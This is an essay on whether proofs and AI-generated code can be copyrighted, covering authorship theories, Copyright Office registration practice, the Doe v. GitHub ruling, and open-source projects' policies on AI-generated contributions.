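A mathematician can get a copyright for a page of explanation but not for a better argument or a theorem, even one that wins a prize. Part of the reason is that lawyers use the word "original" in a special sense. People normally call mathematicians original when they think of something nobody else had thought of. American copyright law requires much less. Under Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Feist*, the creativity can be "crude, humble or obvious", so even a committee's minutes can have a copyright.

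Even with a low threshold, not everything is a work. Buccafusco (2016), in *A Theory of Copyright Authorship*, points out that a new brake pad can be uncopied, slightly creative and fixed in a solid object, yet few people would call it the writing of an author. So authorship must require something more, and theories disagree about what. For proofs, there is also an older doubt about whether people create them at all or only discover them.

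### Three hundred proofs of one theorem

O'Connor explained the rule that nobody can copyright facts by distinguishing creation from discovery. The first person to report a fact "has not created the fact", and census takers in a sense copy their figures from the world. If theorems are like population figures, a mathematician who proves a theorem has only discovered it.

Quadratic reciprocity, which Carl Friedrich Gauss first proved completely in 1796, is a good example. It concerns the remainders that square numbers leave on division by a prime. Suppose you want to know whether any square leaves a remainder of 7 on division by 41. The theorem lets you swap the two primes. Since 41 leaves a remainder of 6 on division by 7, you can ask whether any square does too. The two questions have the same answer unless both primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4, and 41 leaves 1, so the answers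 match here. Squares divided by 7 leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4, so the answer to both questions is no, and Gauss could not have changed it.

But Gauss could choose how to prove the theorem. According to the lecture slides *Three proofs of quadratic reciprocity and their impact on twentieth century mathematics*, the mathematician Franz Lemmermeyer has collected more than 300 proofs, eight of them by Gauss. Many are slight variations on others, but the main ideas differ a good deal. Gauss used induction in one proof and the division of a circle into equal parts in another.

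This variety leads some people who think mathematics is discovered to make an exception. In *Is Mathematics Invented or Discovered?* (Why Are We Here?), the physicist Roger Penrose says that results are "out there" but finds an element of invention in choosing a way to reach them. ThatsMaths' *Invention or Discovery?* (2014) treats definitions as inventions and their consequences as discoveries. The mathematician Timothy Gowers sees the two words as the ends of a spectrum. He observes in *Is Mathematics Discovered or Invented?* (2012) that people's choice of word depends partly on whether a problem has one solution or several, whatever their philosophy.

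A person can choose something without making it, as a climber does when picking one of several routes up a mountain. This objection can be made quite precise for formal proofs. A computer could list every possible text in order of length, and Lean could pick out the ones that prove quadratic reciprocity, so every formal proof of the theorem would eventually appear.

The list would also contain every novel, however, so being on it does not make a text a discovery. Proofs differ from novels because Lean can check a proof without any information about its readers, and no such check exists for whether a novel is good. People therefore discover that a proof is correct. But when a mathematician prefers one proof to 299 others because it shows why the theorem is true, the choice concerns the people who will read it.

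This debate matters less to copyright than one might expect, because theorems are unprotected either way. Theorems fail the originality test if mathematicians discover them, but may be original if mathematicians invent them. Buccafusco thinks it plainly wrong to say that ideas cannot be original to an author. But section 102(b) excludes even original ideas from protection, including the central idea of each of Gauss's proofs.

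### Many programs for one specification

A programmer has more to invent than someone proving a given theorem. For example, a company chooses, rather than discovers, the rule that duplicate invoices fall within 45 days of each other. Once the rule is set, tests separate working programs from broken ones much as Lean separates proofs from failed attempts. An agent that keeps changing its code until the tests pass is searching for a working program.

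Hughes (1988) argues in *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property* that if a programmer can write a program in ten roughly equally efficient ways, the choice among them may show personality. He compares this to the aesthetic side of writing logical proofs. But Samuelson (2016) argues in *Functional Compilations* that although every human-made thing is a compilation at some level, most do not qualify for copyright because their function determines how the parts go together.

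Buccafusco would ask why the programmer made the choice. In *Feist*, Rural could have listed its customers by first name, by telephone number or at random, but it chose alphabetical order by surname because that made the directory easy to use. Buccafusco says this was not authorship. He treats software like a recipe. A cook is an author of the instructions' wording if he writes them in Texan idioms, but not if he picks the words that are easiest to follow.

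This seems too strict. A programmer who arranges a function so her colleagues can understand it is trying to affect their minds, and clarity is often harder to achieve than local colour. Still, neither Hughes's argument nor a more generous version of Buccafusco's helps a user who lets the model choose among ten programs. The invoice programmer wrote one paragraph and tried out the result. If she has read none of the code, the main theories of authorship give her different kinds of claim, none very strong.

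### Labour

The philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that people own their bodies and therefore their labour. He held that someone who mixes their labour with an unowned thing makes it their property, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others".

By Locke's reasoning, Gauss earned something through his work on quadratic reciprocity. But there is only one such theorem, so if he had owned it, other mathematicians would not have had one as good. If he had owned only his wording, they would still have had many other ways to express the theorem. Locke's condition that enough and as good be left for others therefore gives much the same result as copyright law, although *Feist* rejected labour as a basis for copyright.

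Locke also counts the grass his horse has bitten and the "Turfs my Servant has cut" as his own. The programmer could argue that the agent is like the horse, but she only rents the agent, and many other people's work went into it. Locke himself says that a loaf of bread contains the labour of those who broke the oxen and mined the iron for the plough, as well as the baker's. By the same reasoning, the invoice program would contain the labour of the agent's engineers and everyone whose code trained it. The baker can reasonably answer that he paid for his flour, and the programmer's company that it paid for the agent, but this makes the company a buyer rather than an author.

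Hughes distinguishes two reasons why labour might deserve property. The first is that work is unpleasant. The programmer's paragraph took little effort, and Hughes says the theory fails for ideas that arrive like "manna from heaven". She got her code in a similar way. The second is that work produces something of value to other people. The program saves businesses money, and she deserves some credit for seeing the need. But she contributed the idea, so it does not follow that her reward should be a right over the code.

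### Personality

G.W.F. Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* bases property on the will, so that a thing is mine "only in so far as I put my will into it". Hughes develops this into a theory of intellectual property in which works belong to their creators because they express the creators' personalities. The European originality test has a similar basis.

Hughes thinks that constraints leave less room for personality but rarely remove it. A map of Tolkien's Middle-earth can show much more personality than a road map of Ohio. Programmers are more constrained than most artists, but Hughes would ask them what they see in their own work before deciding that it shows nothing of them. Chess players, for example, can recognise one another's moves. The invoice programmer's personality may show in her paragraph, but she has not read the code, so she cannot point to any line of it as characteristic of her.

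The programmer might instead claim the program because she identifies with it. Hughes allows that inventors can come to identify with an invention after making it, as Edison did with the light bulb. He also says that his will occupies a rock from Corsica that he keeps on a shelf, although he has never worked on it or wanted to change it. The programmer could likewise say that she put her will into the program by choosing to keep it.

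Owning the rock does not entitle Hughes to stop anyone from taking a similar one from the same beach. Hegel likewise separated owning a copy from having the right to make more. That right is part of an author's means of expression, so the author may keep it after selling a book. If the programmer expressed nothing in the code, she has a reason to own her copy of the program but not to control anyone else's.

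Hegel's philosophy also probably does not settle what the law should protect. He thought no precise principle could determine when restating someone else's thoughts makes them one's own, and he left plagiarism to people's sense of honour. In *Unnatural Rights*, Schroeder replies to the personality theorists that Hegel rejected natural rights and left particular property rights to practical reason. If so, those theorists cannot cite Hegel to show that a legislature must protect any given kind of work.

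### Speaking to an audience

A third theory treats a work as something an author says. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that a book delivers an act, "a speech", to the public (reproduced in the archive Primary Sources on Copyright). *What's Wrong with Copying?* (Drassinower, 2015) builds a theory of copyright on the same idea. In a talk that IP Osgoode reported, Drassinower called infringement "compelled speech" because the copier uses an author's speech without permission. Under this theory, other people may copy a work to comment on it, because they must be free to reply.

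It is hard to say whose speech the rival uses when he sells the invoice program. The programmer spoke to the agent, in a paragraph the rival never saw, and has said nothing to the readers of the code. Software in general also poses a difficulty for Drassinower's theory, which limits copyright to communicative uses of a work. The rival's customers want to run the program, not hear from its author, so on a strict reading he might be free to sell it even if a person had written every line.

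Buccafusco defines an author more broadly, as a human being who intends to produce some mental effect in an audience, whether a thought or a feeling. This lets him include instrumental music and Jackson Pollock's paintings, which need not communicate any message. The author's intention only has to concern what kind of thing the work is. A sculptor who means to carve a lion is still an author even if everyone sees a house cat.

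Under this definition, code can involve authorship in what it displays on a screen or in how its text is written for human readers. The programmer had no intentions about the code's text. She intended her customers to read a list of suspect invoices, but copyright covers only the way a work produces its effect, and the agent designed the list.

### Intention, understanding and answerability

Buccafusco's theory makes intention a condition of authorship, and he quotes the copyright scholar David Nimmer to the same effect. But a general intention may not be enough. *Causing Copyright* (Balganesh, 2017) argues that copyright law contains an unstated theory of when a person has caused a work. It describes how the photographer David Slater set up a camera to get close-up pictures of monkeys, expecting them to approach, and one of them pressed the buttons and photographed itself. The U.S. Copyright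 Office then clarified that a human being must create a work, which ruled out protection for the picture. Slater had intended to get a picture of that kind and had supplied the equipment, which is arguably more than the programmer did for her code.

The timing of the intention matters too. Buccafusco accepts that a designer who sets out to make a practical bicycle rack, and notices while making it that it is beautiful, can adopt the beauty as his own. He cannot do so six months later because a friend admires the rack. A programmer who has not read her code is in a worse position than the designer, because she has noticed nothing in it to adopt.

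The law does not require authors to understand their work. In a passage Buccafusco quotes, Judge Learned Hand imagined in 1921 that poetry might be made of invented syllables. A mathematician who misunderstands her own proof is still the article's author, and a referee does not become its author by understanding the proof perfectly. A programmer who later read and understood every line of AI-generated code would be in the referee's position, although she could then start revising the code.

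Understanding matters more to a proof's usefulness to other mathematicians than to its copyright. The philosophy paper *Epistemic Value of Proof* concludes that generating correct proofs does not in itself contribute to mathematics. That may be right, but copyright does not require a work to contribute anything.

Answerability, the requirement that someone explain, defend or correct the work, fits the communication theory well. Hayes's *Book Note* describes Drassinower's audiences as interlocutors, and a conversation needs someone to reply to. Yet copyright also covers anonymous pamphlets and the works of authors who have just died, so it cannot depend on anyone being available to answer.

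Being responsible for a work also doesn't make someone its author. A manager who signs a letter without reading it is responsible for it, but the secretary wrote it. If the invoice program produces false accusations against suppliers, the company will have to apologise, whoever wrote the code.

An AI system might meet some of these conditions better than the programmer does. If understanding means being able to explain a proof, answer questions about it and repair a faulty step, current systems often show it. An agent that puts a joke in a code comment also seems to be writing for a reader. Some philosophers would call this an intention because it guides what the system writes, while others would first want evidence that the system has experiences.

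Buccafusco's definition excludes machines in any case, because he argues that copyright should go only to creators whom its incentives could plausibly affect, and today's AI systems do not work for royalties. These systems are also only partly answerable for their work, since they can fix a bug when asked but cannot be sued or pay compensation. A legislature could change that by making them legal persons, as companies are. At present, only the programmer has the legal standing to be an author, even though the agent chose the lines of code.

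### Two users with the same function

Two programmers who have never met might ask the same model for a function that flags duplicate invoices and get the same twelve lines. The programmers resemble O'Connor's two poets with identical poems, neither of whom infringes the other's copyright. The communication theory explains the lack of infringement well, since two people can say the same sentence without either using the other's speech.

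If the programmers are not authors, neither has a copyright. If they are, each can sue only someone who copied her version. Identical text is normally good evidence of copying, but a defendant would say that he got the lines from the model, and for a function this short a court might well believe him. Two separate requests are much less likely to produce the same 3,000 lines, so the company could still use an exact match as evidence against its rival.

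Another difference is that the poets' poems match by coincidence, while the programmers' functions match because they came from the same model. The programmers are more like two people who copy a passage from the same old book. Although they haven't copied from each other, neither passage is original.

Two tourists who photograph a mountain from the same viewpoint can each have a copyright, even if their pictures are almost the same. The mountain accounts for most of the similarity, but each tourist chose the framing and the moment. Programmers who chose only the rule for finding duplicates made no comparable choices that could support a claim.

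The functions might also match because the model reproduced code from its training data. Both versions would then come from a third person's work, and the programmers could hardly claim independent creation, even though neither had seen the original. They would infringe that person's copyright only if the model had reproduced something protected, such as the comment about tired suppliers.

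## Registering, owning and enforcing rights in AI-assisted code

Two programmers who happen to share twelve lines of code are unlikely to go to court over them, but companies have more at stake because AI now writes a large part of their code. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have reported shares ranging from about 20 to 80 percent for themselves. Guadamuz also cites a survey in which two thirds of technology leaders said they used AI to generate or rework a significant amount of code, and a report that puts AI-authored code at about half of all new code. Bloomberg Government cites an October 2025 survey in which developers estimated that 42 percent of code was AI-generated or AI-assisted.

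None of these figures measures how much code lacks a human author. The 42 percent, for example, includes code that a person wrote and an AI system tidied up, as well as code that nobody has read. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also sell coding tools, which gives them a reason to quote high numbers. But even if the true share is half of what they report, a company that registers, sells or sues over a recent program will usually have to deal with parts that no person wrote.

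### Filling in the form

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) took effect on 16 March 2023. It tells applicants to disclose AI-generated content that is more than *de minimis*, or trivial, and to explain briefly what the human author contributed. Suppose the company wants to register the 4,000-line invoice program, in which the programmer wrote 600 lines and the agent wrote the rest. It would take these steps:

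1. Use the Standard Application, because the Office's other forms have no space for excluding AI-generated material.
2. Name itself as the author, since the programmer wrote her part as its employee. It should not list the agent or the agent's maker.
3. Describe the human contribution under "Author Created", for example as interface code, revisions to AI-generated code, and the arrangement of the modules.
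4. Exclude the agent's part under "Material Excluded", with a phrase such as "source code generated by artificial intelligence".
5. Repeat the human contribution under "New Material Included".

In the U.S. Copyright Office's webinar *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), officials said that a brief general statement on the form is enough and that applicants will not have to submit a spreadsheet of every use of AI. Applicants can leave AI-generated material in the copies they deposit and do not have to mark which parts are AI-generated.

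Robert Kasunic, who headed registration policy, said applicants should decide whether AI-generated material is trivial by asking whether it would meet the *Feist* standard on its own if a person had made it. He declined to set a threshold in words or notes. An author who uses AI to check spelling has nothing to disclose. But a children's author who got stuck six or seven times and had an AI system supply two rhyming lines each time should disclaim those lines.

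This test is hard to apply to code. Filtration would remove nearly all of a twelve-line function, so a company might not need to disclose one that AI completed. But the example of the rhymes suggests that small passages count, and a program with hundreds of accepted completions almost certainly needs a disclosure. It makes sense to disclose when in doubt, because a disclosure takes only a phrase and gives up only protection that the company probably never had. An applicant who is unsure how to describe the AI-generated material can just say that the work contains some, and the Office will get in touch.

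Software companies also have to exclude code from their own earlier releases. The officials gave the example of Clothing Maker 3.0, a program that contained code from versions 1.0 and 2.0. The owner had to tick a box to exclude the published code, and the registration covered only what was new. A second release of the invoice program would therefore need one exclusion for the old code and another for the agent's new code.

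Kasunic suggested that authors could avoid disclosing anything by registering the human-written version before AI changes it. If an author writes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it, anyone who copies the English version also copies the Spanish one, so registering the Spanish version is enough to sue. This would suit a company that wants an agent to convert an old Python program, written by its staff, to Java. It would help much less with the invoice program, because a rival could copy the agent's modules without copying anything the programmer wrote.

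The U.S. Copyright Office does not seem to have replaced these instructions. In February 2026, its AI page listed no registration guidance later than 2023. In September its home page still linked to the third edition of the Compendium, its manual for examiners. When the Office updated that edition in January 2021, it said it had no plans to revise it for works created by AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Updates to Third Edition of Compendium of Practices* (2021). The January 2025 report explains the Office's view of authorship more fully, but the steps on the form appear unchanged.

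### Concealment, refusal and proof

By June 2023 the Copyright Office, which receives about half a million applications a year, knew of fewer than 100 claims that included generative AI content. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of such works, which is still very few. Perhaps most people who use AI don't register their work, but some have probably registered it without mentioning AI.

An applicant who leaves essential information out of a registration application takes two risks. The Copyright Office may cancel the registration if it learns of the omission. A court may also disregard the registration under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, but only if the applicant knew the application contained inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake about the law,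 like one about the facts, can excuse the applicant, though deliberately avoiding the truth does not.

If the company registered the first invoice program, which the agent wrote entirely, and knowingly concealed the agent's role, it would meet both conditions. The 4,000-line program is a harder case. The Office would probably have registered the programmer's part with a disclaimer, so the company could argue that disclosing the agent's role would not have led to a refusal, and it might keep its certificate. But the certificate would help it little, since according to Kasunic, an owner cannot base an infringement suit on undisclosed AI-generated content merely because the registration is still valid.

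The company can correct its mistake. If the application is still pending, it can contact the Office, which will add a note for the examiner. If the Office has already registered the program, the company can file a supplementary registration that excludes the AI-generated code. The original registration stays on the record with its own date, and a court can decide which date applies.

If the Copyright Office refuses an application from a company that disclosed an agent's work, the company can still go to court. Kasunic pointed out that the current Copyright Act lets applicants sue for infringement after a refusal, or challenge the refusal itself. A judge would then decide whether the program has an author and could disagree with the Office. The company would lack a registration certificate, which normally counts as evidence that a copyright is valid. That is a disadvantage, but a smaller one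 than having a judge learn that the company had hidden the agent's work.

Even a properly completed registration shows the public only that the program contains AI-generated code, not where that code is. Erik Bertin, Kasunic's deputy, called the disclosure a "flag" and said that courts and the parties could decide what to make of it. For this reason Bloomberg Government describes registering AI-assisted code as "deceptively easy". The company may have to separate the human's lines from the agent's in a lawsuit years later, after the programmer who knew the difference has left.

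### Why contracts and employment do not fill the gap

An agent's terms of service can stop its maker from claiming a customer's program, but they do not promise that anyone owns a copyright in it. In 2025 the standard terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic assigned to the customer whatever rights the company had in the output, "if any", and GitHub's said that it did not own Copilot's suggestions. Companies that buy access to an agent often find such terms reassuring. The terms are similar to a quitclaim deed in property law, in which someone gives up any interest they may have in a house without saying that they have one.

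A promise between two businesses also cannot create copyright. If the invoice company is sold to a larger firm and guarantees that it owns the copyright in all its software, the guarantee may be false. The buyer could then recover some of the price, but it would not gain a right to stop copying. Commentary reposted by Currier (2026) advises businesses not to draft vendor agreements or employee policies as if all AI-assisted output were protectable or exclusively theirs.

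The work-made-for-hire rule gives the company only the programmer's 600 lines, because the agent is not an employee and has no authorship to pass on. If she were a freelancer, the company would need a signed transfer even for those lines. One file may thus contain lines that the company owns automatically, lines it owns only with a signed transfer, and lines that nobody owns.

The gap matters most when an employee leaves. If the programmer had written the invoice program by hand and taken a copy to her next job, her old employer could sue her for infringement. If the agent wrote it, neither of them has a copyright, and the company would have to rely on her duty to keep its information confidential. There would also be no copyright in a program that she had an agent write at home in the evening, so the two sides would not have the usual copyright dispute over whether she made it as part of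 her job.

### Secrecy, licences and records

Many companies now rely on trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. That can include the matching rule and the design of the program. But the protection ends if the company publishes the information, and a rival may lawfully reverse engineer the product or develop the same thing independently. A company can keep the source code to itself if it runs the program on its own servers, but if it delivers source code to customers, it needs each of them to promise confidentiality. In either case, the company must also check what the agent's maker is allowed to do with the code it receives.

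Secrecy can also conflict with registration, which requires some public disclosure. In Bloomberg Government, the lawyer Michael Justus suggests that a company might register some of its human-written specifications and designs but keep the most sensitive ones secret. He also mentions patents, which can protect a new method but have strict eligibility rules and require the applicant to publish the method.

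Licence terms can bind customers even when there is no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a CD-ROM of telephone listings under a licence that barred commercial use, then sold access to the listings online. The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not cover the listings, since *Feist* had put such facts in the public domain, but it enforced the licence against him. The judges added that the licence would not affect someone who found the disc in the street. Likewise, the invoice company's licence would not bind a rival that never agreed to it. Other courts have held that federal copyright law overrides some contract claims of this kind. Justus adds that a contract may cap the damages, whereas a copyright owner may be able to claim statutory damages and attorney's fees.

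The table shows roughly where each kind of protection would help the company if the agent wrote most of the program.

| What the rival did | Copyright | Trade secret | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired an employee who took the source code | Human-written parts only | Probably, if the company kept the code secret | Against the employee |
| Bought the program and resold copies | Human-written parts only | Only if customers had to keep the code confidential | Yes, if the licence forbids it |
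| Copied source code that the company had published | Human-written parts only | No | Usually not |
| Had its own agent write a program that does the same | No | No, unless it used secret information | No, unless it had agreed not to |

Since copyright in the first three rows depends on the human-written parts, companies also keep records of who wrote what. Justus mentions notes, logs and labels on each change to the code. For the invoice program, such a log might include these entries:

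```text
041  human  interfaces.py  wrote 200 lines
057  agent  report.py      generated 310 lines from section 4 of the specification
058  human  report.py      replaced 55 lines; findings now tell the story of each invoice
059  human  -              rejected the agent's plan to merge modules 6 and 7
```

Entry 058 is probably the most useful after the first, because it identifies both the programmer's lines and a presentation choice that the program's function did not require. Justus thinks that records of rejected suggestions, such as 059, may be equally important. That seems optimistic in the United States, where approving or rejecting somebody else's work does not make a person its author. Entry 059 could support a claim to the arrangement of the modules, but not to the code inside them.

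Records have other weaknesses. Some tools supposedly distinguish human-written lines from AI-generated ones automatically, but Justus says nobody has tested them as evidence of copyright. A count of lines also doesn't show that any of them were creative. Programmers in a hurry may not keep a log at all, and one the company reconstructs for a lawsuit is much weaker evidence, as the Chinese claimant found after re-enacting the making of a cat pendant.

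In a lawsuit, the company would probably have to produce the log, which would also show the rival's lawyers which 3,400 lines their client was free to copy. Keeping a log is still worthwhile, because the company has to prove its own authorship and would otherwise have little evidence of it.

### Doe v. GitHub

In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex had been trained on billions of lines of public code, including the programmers' own. They had published their code on GitHub under open-source licences, which commonly require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name and copyright notice. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the notices.

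EFF (2025) noted that the plaintiffs did not claim that the output infringed their copyrights. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which forbids intentionally removing or altering *copyright management information*, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. It also forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed this information without authority. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, so a tool with many users could cost its makers a great deal.

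The trial judge, Jon Tigar, held that the section applies only when someone removes the information from an identical copy. The programmers' own complaint, quoted in the Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024), alleged that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often" a modification, and it counted code that merely "recreates the same algorithm" as a modification. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) reports that Tigar relied on that admission. The same complaint already included examples of Copilot reproducing the programmers' own code. The programmers revised it once more, but Tigar dismissed the claim again because they had not plausibly alleged identical copies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). He let their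 breach of contract claims continue.

The programmers appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the court that they could bring the case because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but that they had not described a violation. In his view, Copilot creates new works that never had notices, rather than removing notices from copies of existing works. According to a passage quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), the lack of a notice on "a similar or derivative work" is not enough without facts showing that someone removed or altered a notice.

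Calling the output new is a little strange, since the complaint included examples that were "essentially verbatim". But the statute forbids removing a notice, and a copy can lack one without anyone having removed it. Someone who memorises a poem and writes it down without the poet's name may infringe the copyright, but has not removed the name from anything. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) interprets the section more broadly, as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its copyright information too, because Congress wanted internet users to know the terms that apply. That reading would help open-source authors more, but Miller's better fits the words "remove or alter".

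Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision on behalf of EFF as a win for programmers and internet users. EFF and CCIA, a technology trade group that supported the defendants, had both filed briefs in the case. Even CCIA says that the ruling is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code. A close resemblance between the output and an earlier program can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

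The ruling leaves several other matters open:

- **Training.** The programmers also argued that the companies had violated the section through the inputs to their AI systems. The judges did not consider this because the programmers had not given the court enough notice of the theory, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Another plaintiff could raise it properly.
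- **Contract.** Two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal.
- **Infringement.** Nobody asked the judges whether Copilot's output, or its training, infringed anyone's copyright.

### Output that infringes but has no owner

The last of these questions matters most to companies that use agents. Suppose the agent writing the invoice program reproduces 150 lines of an open-source library for reading dates, including its author's comments. The invoice company has no copyright in those lines, but the library's author does. If enough of the copied material remains after filtration, the author can sue the company for infringement.

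The company can be liable for code it does not own because ownership and infringement are separate questions. To own a copyright, the company needs a human author whose rights it holds. It can infringe a copyright just by copying protected expression that came from somebody else, or by selling the copies. Selling a photocopy of a novel, for example, infringes the novelist's copyright even though the photocopy has no author of its own.

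In the United States, the company could not escape liability by showing that it didn't know about the library, although a court might reduce the damages. It would also struggle to argue that the agent had created the lines independently if the library was in the training data. Some vendors promise to pay for such claims against business customers, subject to various conditions. This promise covers the cost but does not give the customer permission to keep using the code.

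Filtration limits what the company can infringe as well as what it can own. If the agent had only used the library's method of reading dates, the library's author would have no claim. Much of what the GitHub programmers complained of may have been like this, since copyright does not protect algorithms. A short, conventional routine is also fairly safe to use. The risk comes from long or distinctive passages, which a programmer who accepts the agent's code without reading it is unlikely to notice.

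The copied lines also complicate registration. The Office expects applicants to exclude substantial material that someone else owns, as well as AI-generated material. The company cannot exclude lines it does not know about, but an honest mistake should not invalidate its certificate, because section 411(b) applies only to inaccuracies the applicant knew of.

If the rival sells copies of the invoice program, it copies the library too, so the library's author could sue both businesses. The company could not sue the rival for copying those 150 lines, but it would still have to replace them or comply with the library's licence.

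## Open-source licences on code that may have no author

The date library's licence binds the invoice company only because somebody owns the copyright in the library. If an agent had originally written those 150 lines and nobody had reworked them, the company could probably ignore the licence.

Copying or changing someone else's program without permission normally infringes copyright, so FSFE describes software as illegal to share by default. An open-source licence gives the owner's permission on certain conditions, and a user who breaks them infringes copyright. If nobody owns the code, users need no permission, and nobody can hold them to the conditions.

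### What permissive and copyleft projects lose

Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence and the Apache licence that mathlib uses, let people use a program even in a closed product if they keep the copyright notice and the text of the licence. If the code has no owner, its developers cannot insist on that credit. Some developers care a great deal about credit, as the suit against GitHub showed, but users can do much the same things with the code either way.

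A *copyleft* licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass it on under the same terms, with the source code. This is meant to stop a company from improving a free program and releasing the result as closed software, and it can be enforced only through a copyright claim. Youssuff (2026), in *AI Code is Hollowing Out Open Source*, argues that copyleft projects lose value with every generated contribution they accept, because anyone can move that code into closed software. In *Artificial Code*, the law professor Clark Asay finds it ironic that free software gave AI developers a vast and legally low-risk supply of training material for systems that now threaten free software's legal basis.

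Suppose volunteers publish an accounting program under the GPL. People wrote 30 of its 40 files, and an AI agent wrote the other 10. An American company wants to use parts of the program in a closed-source product, and a court follows the U.S. Copyright Office's view of authorship.

| What the company takes | Whether the GPL binds it |
|---|---|
| The whole program | Yes, because it copies the 30 human-written files |
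| `currency.py`, a generated file that works on its own | No |
| `menu.py`, a generated file that calls a dozen human-written ones | Not for this file, but it is useless unless the company also copies or replaces the others |
| `tax.py`, a generated file of 300 lines in which a volunteer rewrote 80 | Only for the 80 lines, and only if enough of them survive filtration |

The volunteers can still offer the whole program under the GPL, since including public-domain material does not breach it. They also keep `currency.py`, but they lose any claim to the company's improvements to that file, and copyleft exists to secure such claims.

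The size of the loss therefore depends on both how many files an agent wrote and how the files fit together. Youssuff predicts that projects like this will soon become irrelevant. That seems exaggerated for an operating system kernel, where few files are useful on their own, but it could come true for a collection of small independent tools.

### The FSFE's advice

FSFE thinks a developer can still own a program built from generated parts. It compares such a program to *Zarya of the Dawn*, where Kashtanova owned the arrangement of the pictures but not the pictures themselves. It therefore advises developers to design the structure themselves rather than have an AI system produce a complete program. This would help the volunteers against a company that copied all 40 files, but it would not help them keep `currency.py`.

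The same file may also have an owner in one country and none in another. In Britain, section 9(3) might give `currency.py` an owner who could license it. An Italian law in force since October 2025 protects works people create with AI only if they result from the human author's own intellectual work, so an unedited file would probably be unprotected there. Since the volunteers distribute their program everywhere, a licence notice on the file still has some use, but its claim of ownership may be false in most places.

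FSFE uses the heading "Copyfraud", a common term for claiming copyright in public-domain material, for a warning about hiding the use of AI. It says it is nearly impossible to tell whether a person wrote a given line, so projects depend on what contributors tell them. Contributors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because licensing is much simpler if they appear to have written everything. But generated code may copy somebody else's, and a project that does not know which code is generated will have trouble finding the copied part.

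The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, recommends that contributors record in machine-readable form which AI system and version they used and how it helped. FSFE repeats this recommendation and also suggests keeping a record of the human work.

As with the invoice company's log, a copier could also use such records to see which parts are free to take. Hiding this information might deter some companies, but the volunteers would have no copyright to enforce in those parts. The volunteers would do better to apply the licence expressly to the human-written parts and to whatever rights exist in the rest.

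### Projects that refuse generated code

Projects that ban generated code have mostly cited a different risk, that the code might belong to somebody else. NetBSD, an operating system, already had a rule against "tainted" code. Developers who wanted to add another person's code had to check its licence and confirm with the author that none of it was copied. A developer cannot reliably find out from a model whether its code was copied. In May 2024, according to NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), the project added a presumption that generated code is tainted. Developers need prior written approval from the core team to use it.

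The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, had voted unanimously for a stricter rule a month earlier. Górny (2024) announced that contributors could not submit anything created with the help of AI language tools. The council can revisit the ban for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns.

The QEMU project, which develops a computer emulator, still refused AI-generated code in late August 2026. Its *Code provenance* policy lets contributors use AI for research and debugging if none of the AI's output ends up in the contribution. According to the policy, even if a model is trained only on open-source code, that code comes under many licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's.

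Open Source Says No, a community catalogue, listed 22 projects with AI bans in November 2026. One of them, stb, is a set of libraries that its developers place in the public domain. Their ban cannot be meant to keep licence conditions enforceable, because stb has none.

Some QEMU developers want to relax the rule. In 2025 Paolo Bonzini proposed an exception for mechanical changes, where the creativity lies in deciding what to change rather than how to change it. His May 2026 proposal in *docs/devel* (Bonzini, 2026) would allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. He argues that projects which accept generated code have had no serious legal trouble so far. That is fairly weak evidence, since an owner has to notice the copying before taking legal action. But the limits make sense even if the risk is real, because a project can easily delete a copied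 test, while a core component is harder to remove once other code depends on it.

The proposal also let individual maintainers approve larger contributions. Another developer, Peter Maydell, objected that if the aim is to limit the damage from copied code, the whole project should follow the same rule. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was very unlikely. The August text of the policy still contained the full ban.

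In November 2026, Libreboot, which makes free firmware for starting computers, replaced its total ban on AI-generated code with a policy of reducing it (Linuxiac, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*, 2026). That autumn, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* (2026) proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS.

### Projects that rely on a responsible human

The Linux kernel accepts generated code, but its *AI Coding Assistants* policy requires the person who submits it to review all of it, ensure it complies with the kernel's licence (GPL version 2), and take full responsibility for it. The policy followed a discussion at a 2025 maintainers' meeting and shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The maintainers also agreed that purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome.

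Contributors disclose AI help in a line called "Assisted-by". The line originally named the model, but in July 2026 Brauner (2026) shortened the required text in *coding-assistants* to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and were of little use to reviewers. The Conservancy recommends recording more. Reviewers can see from the tag alone that AI was used, but it would not help anyone work out years later which lines a person wrote.

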